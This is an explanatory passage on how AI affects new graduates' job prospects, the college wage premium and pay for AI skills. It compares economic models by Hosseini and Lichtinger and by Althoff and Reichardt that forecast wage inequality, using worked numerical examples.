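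Frank and colleagues found a similar problem in about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later were less likely than earlier graduates to start in jobs highly exposed to AI. For the classes of 2021 and 2022, this began before ChatGPT was released. These graduates were also less likely to start in well-paid jobs, so the difficulty was not specific to work that AI can do.

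Studying skills that AI has did not seem to hurt graduates either. The researchers used course descriptions from US universities to estimate how closely each graduate's courses matched tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with a closer match found their first jobs slightly sooner. This could reflect the kind of student who chooses such courses, and the descriptions date from 2017 or earlier. But if AI had made those skills worthless, one would expect these graduates to have taken longer to find work.

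Some national data look better for new graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports job growth in the occupations that young graduates tend to enter. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't need a degree has risen slightly over the past three years but is still below its 2017 level. The institute concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weakness in the job market for young graduates.

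Graduates as a group therefore don't face clearly lower demand. Those with several years of experience have remained employed in exposed occupations, but those looking for a first job have had more trouble finding one, probably partly because of AI. Experience may protect workers without degrees less. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs also appears among workers in their late twenties.

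## Will AI raise or lower the pay advantage of education?

Graduates in the United States still earn far more than workers without a degree, but their advantage has shrunk since 2022. AI may explain some of this decline, because pay has grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists' models give different predictions of what will happen next, partly because they differ on how much AI will help less skilled people do work that now pays well.

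### Extra pay for AI skills

Estimates of the extra pay for AI skills range from less than 10% to more than 60%. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) reports an average of 62%, up from 57% a year earlier. The figure is 118% in consumer markets and 16% in the public sector. *Pay and Beyond* cites roughly 23% (26% when converted exactly from logarithms) from the Oxford study that compared skills with degrees, and about 9% from another British study, which covered AI and cybersecurity skills.

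Some of this money goes to people who would earn more anyway. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) points out that people with AI skills may be more motivated or adaptable, or have gone to elite universities. The researchers therefore generated CVs that differed in whether the applicant had AI skills and who had certified them. Listing AI skills improved applicants' hiring prospects, but the experiment didn't test pay.

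*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares people who started jobs in the same occupation, firm and metropolitan area. Those who listed generative AI skills on their online profiles had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than those who didn't. The pay data come from Revelio Labs, which estimates starting pay partly from job title and seniority, so some of this premium may reflect more senior jobs.

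Starting pay also fell in the groups where these skills became more common. Suppose a bank used to pay all ten of its new analysts $80,000, and now pays $82,000 to three with AI skills and $76,000 to seven without them. Those with AI skills earn 8% more than the others, but average starting pay has fallen to $77,800. The premium for AI skills can therefore grow while the premium for the education these analysts share shrinks.

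### The college wage premium since 2022

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*, US college graduates' pay advantage over workers with a high school education doubled between 1980 and 2000, to 79%. It then stopped growing, and in 2023 it was slightly below its 2000 level. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) attributes this mainly to slower growth in technology-driven demand for graduates. In the model by Hassan and colleagues, the pay advantage starts to fall in the 2010s even without AI.

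The fall since 2022 has been sharper. The paper whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution is also by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, and it measures a drop in the premium from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. If these are logarithms, as is usual in this research, graduates' advantage went from 87% to 78%. (The levels are not comparable with the Minneapolis Fed's, which come from different data.)

The researchers link about 28% of this drop to AI exposure. By 2026, going from no exposure to full exposure was associated with a fall of 0.086 in the logarithm of pay. Their figures imply that graduates' jobs are more exposed than other people's by about one-sixth of the scale, which corresponds to about 0.014 of the total drop of 0.051. They call the result noncausal. The blogger does not think AI is driving the change.

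This calculation assumes that exposure affects everyone in an occupation equally, whatever their education. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) tests whether education now pays less within exposed occupations. It uses US earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT, an extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% more pay in the most exposed group. Afterwards, this return fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the return in the least exposed group. Over four years of college, that would reduce the pay advantage of a degree from about 35% to 32%.

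Their explanation is that AI supplies the kind of knowledge that people can write down and teach. In the simplest version of their model,

$$\text{return to a year of schooling} \propto \frac{E}{E+M},$$

where $E$ is the knowledge a worker brings from school and $M$ is the knowledge AI supplies. If $M$ grows from nothing to 8% of $E$, the return falls by 7%, about as much as they estimate. Graduates need not become less productive or earn less. Their schooling just sets them apart less from colleagues who can ask a chatbot.

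The return to an extra year of experience changed too, rising for people about three years into their careers and falling for those with 25 years behind them. The researchers suggest that AI can't easily supply judgement learned through practice but makes some old routines obsolete.

The timing supports a link with AI. Returns to schooling in the two groups of occupations moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release, and a test that used the beginning of the pandemic as the start date found no effect. But the estimate is a comparison between the two groups, so part of it could come from returns rising in the least exposed occupations.

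The subject a graduate studied also matters. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects had employment 5 percentage points lower and initial earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

### Lower pay without fewer jobs

Azar and colleagues based their main results on official US data for 431 occupations in industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. They compared occupations within the same industry and adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure was associated with 4.9% lower median hourly pay in 2025. They detected no change in employment.

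The 4.9% is also relative. If pay in a lightly exposed occupation had risen by 6% after inflation, pay in a heavily exposed one would still have risen by almost 1%. The size of the estimate depends on how the researchers weighted the data to make more and less exposed occupations comparable. Without those weights, the average effect since ChatGPT's release is about a quarter as large, though still statistically significant.

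Starting pay, which reacts faster than the pay of existing staff, was 10.8% lower by mid-2026 on the same comparison. Adjusting for new recruits' college education hardly changed this estimate, so a drop in graduate hiring explains little of the fall. The fall was largest in junior positions, even among staff over 40, and was not statistically significant in senior ones. This fits the finding by Levy Yeyati and colleagues that the first years of experience have become more valuable.

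Pay can fall without job losses if workers have fewer other jobs to go to, because employers have less reason to raise pay when they don't expect their staff to receive better offers. Workers in highly exposed jobs became 2.8 percentage points a year less likely to move straight to another job, a drop of 29% from the earlier rate. They were no more likely to drop out of work for long.

Steady employment makes it harder to tell whether AI is mainly taking over tasks in these occupations or letting more people do the work. Both could be happening, or three years may be too short for employment to adjust.

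### Higher productivity against easier entry

Two teams of economists have built models that forecast wage inequality. Neither team forecasts the college wage premium, but it would probably move in the same direction because well-paid occupations employ many graduates.

Hosseini and Lichtinger start from Autor and Thompson's idea that expertise pays because it keeps other people out. They score each of 923 US occupations on two indices. "Potential Productivity Gain" is the share of working time that AI could save, which averages 17%. "Potential Supply Shift" is the share of the whole workforce that AI would newly qualify for the occupation:

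$$\text{supply shift} = F(R) - F(R').$$

Here $R$ is the training an occupation requires now, $R'$ is the training it would require with AI, and $F$ is the share of workers with less than a given amount of training. Suppose an occupation requires 12 months of training and 80% of workers have less than that. If AI cuts the requirement to six months, and 65% of workers have less than six months, the supply shift is 15 percentage points. The average shift across occupations is 11 percentage points.

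Occupations with the same exposure can have very different supply shifts. AI could automate about 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, the automatable tasks include grading and preparing course material, which take some expertise, and the supply shift is close to 30 points. For engineers, the tasks are mostly easier ones such as keeping records, and very few other workers are close to qualifying as engineers, so the supply shift is near zero.

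The model then calculates how pay changes once workers have moved between occupations. The ratio in the table, converted from the paper's logarithms, compares pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile with pay in one at the 10th. The variance measures how spread out pay is across all occupations.

| What AI changes | 90–10 pay ratio | Variance of log pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.17 | 0.201 |
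| Entry requirements only | 2.90 | 0.187 |
| Productivity only | 3.88 | 0.253 |
| Both | 3.46 | 0.230 |

On balance, inequality between occupations rises because productivity gains are larger in more expert occupations. At the very top, these gains also bring little new competition, since few people are just short of qualifying as surgeons, for example. Easier entry partly offsets this by bringing more competition into well-paid occupations and by raising pay at the bottom, as some workers leave for better jobs.

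A second version of the model follows workers over time and accounts for how long it takes to retrain from one occupation to another. In this version, AI cuts average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. This lowers the variance of log pay by about 9% in the long run, and four-fifths of that drop comes within nine years. The 9% is not a forecast of AI's overall effect, because this version leaves out productivity gains. Some of its results are also extreme. For example, employment of lawyers, judges and related workers would more than double, and their pay would fall by about 17%.

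### When AI makes tasks simpler

Althoff and Reichardt reach the opposite conclusion in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. In their model, AI can speed up a task for everyone, take it over, or simplify it by reducing the skill it requires. They used a survey that followed a group of Americans' careers from age 25 until 2022 to estimate how skill affects pay.

Simplification helps underqualified workers most because, in the model, their output in a task shrinks with the square of the gap between the skill they have and the skill the task requires. The table applies this formula to one skill, on a scale from 1 to 7, when AI lowers the requirement by one step, which was the most common change in the paper's middle scenario for AI progress.

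| Worker's skill | Output before, compared with a fully qualified worker | Output after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirement | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One step short | 96% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Two steps short | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| Three steps short | 67% | 84% | 25% |

In the middle scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th falls by 24%. The ratio falls by 13% with slow AI progress and by 33% with rapid progress. Almost all of the growth in average wages comes from speeding up and automating tasks. Simplifying tasks slightly reduces average wages, because people learn less from easier work, but without it inequality would rise slightly instead of falling.

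In the model, verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills hold up better. Degrees in engineering and architecture gain value relative to other subjects, and degrees in law, political science and philosophy lose it. If this is right, the average pay advantage of a degree could hide growing pay differences among graduates. However, the model has no unemployment, so everyone whose occupation shrinks finds another job.

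### Why the forecasts differ

The two models measure different kinds of inequality. Hosseini and Lichtinger give everyone in an occupation the same pay, so they can only compare occupations, whereas Althoff and Reichardt compare individual workers. Suppose two clerks earn $20 and $30 an hour and two analysts earn $50 and $90. AI then helps the weaker analyst catch up, and the analysts earn $70 and $80. The gap between the average analyst and the average clerk grows from $45 to $50, but the ratio of the highest wage to the lowest falls from 4.5 to 4.

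They also assume different things about demand. The elasticity of substitution between occupations measures how readily buyers switch to an occupation's work when it becomes cheaper. Hosseini and Lichtinger set it at 5, which they call a standard value. Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's wage formula, pay in an occupation is proportional to

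$$A^{\,1-1/\sigma}\,L^{-1/\sigma},$$

where $A$ is output per worker, $L$ is the number of workers and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. The choice makes a large difference to relative pay:

| Change in one occupation | Effect on its pay if σ = 5 | If σ = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker rises by 10% | +7.9% | +3.5% |
| Number of workers rises by 10% | −1.9% | −5.9% |

With the lower value, productivity gains would widen pay gaps less than half as much, and new competition would narrow them about three times as much. That could well reverse Hosseini and Lichtinger's main result.

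The estimated size of the simplification effect depends on judgements by language models. Hosseini and Lichtinger had GPT-5.2 rate 19,265 tasks on how much expertise each requires, how long people need to learn it, whether AI could take it over and how much expertise it would require with AI's help. They used a smaller model to estimate retraining times and took their figures for time saved from an earlier exposure index. Althoff and Reichardt used several language models to rate the skills each task requires and the time AI would save, and to judge which tasks AI could automate and how much it would simplify the others.

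Both teams checked the ratings of today's tasks against other data, with fairly good results. For instance, Althoff and Reichardt's ratings of economists' tasks correlated at 0.70 with those of two human experts. But the forecasts depend more on how AI will change the tasks, which is harder to check. In one test, Althoff and Reichardt find that US job advertisements have used fewer specialised words since 2022 in occupations where they predict more simplification. However, employers using chatbots to write their advertisements could produce the same pattern, since chatbot text tends to be more generic. Experiments are better evidence, and both papers cite one by Cruces and colleagues in which an AI assistant narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people on a business problem.

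### Who uses AI

AI can't simplify work for people who don't use it. Suppose using AI raises graduates' output by 10% and other workers' output by 20%, and pay rises in proportion. If everyone uses it, a college wage premium of 60% falls to 47%. If 70% of graduates but only 30% of other workers use it, average output rises by 7% among graduates and 6% among the rest, and the premium rises slightly to 61.5%.

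Althoff and Reichardt add this problem to their model as a cost of adoption, which covers training and reorganisation. They estimated it from US surveys of AI use at work, comparing people with different levels of education in the same occupation. The cost ranges from 28% of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly to 22% for the quarter who learn fastest, with education standing in for learning ability. A firm adopts AI for a worker only if

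$$(1-\text{cost}) \times \text{output with AI} > \text{output without AI}.$$

AI is worth adopting for the slowest learners only if it raises their output by at least 39%, compared with 28% for the fastest.

With these costs, the 90–10 wage ratio falls by 15% instead of 24%, and average wages rise by 0.3% instead of 28%. Inequality still falls because the least skilled workers often gain enough to justify the cost. But because average wages barely grow, some better-paid workers would probably earn less.

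The surveys date from June to November 2024, and AI use has spread since then. *Pay and Beyond* cites OECD figures showing that around 20% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 7% in 2021. The increase doesn't show that the gap between graduates and other workers has closed, because larger and more innovative firms use AI more and may also employ more graduates.

Althoff and Reichardt got similar results when they halved or doubled the differences in cost between fast and slow learners, so the overall cost of adopting AI matters more in their model than the education gap. But firms in the model can adopt AI for any worker who would gain enough from it. If employers instead give AI tools mainly to staff in graduate jobs, the education gap could cancel out much more of the benefit of simplification.
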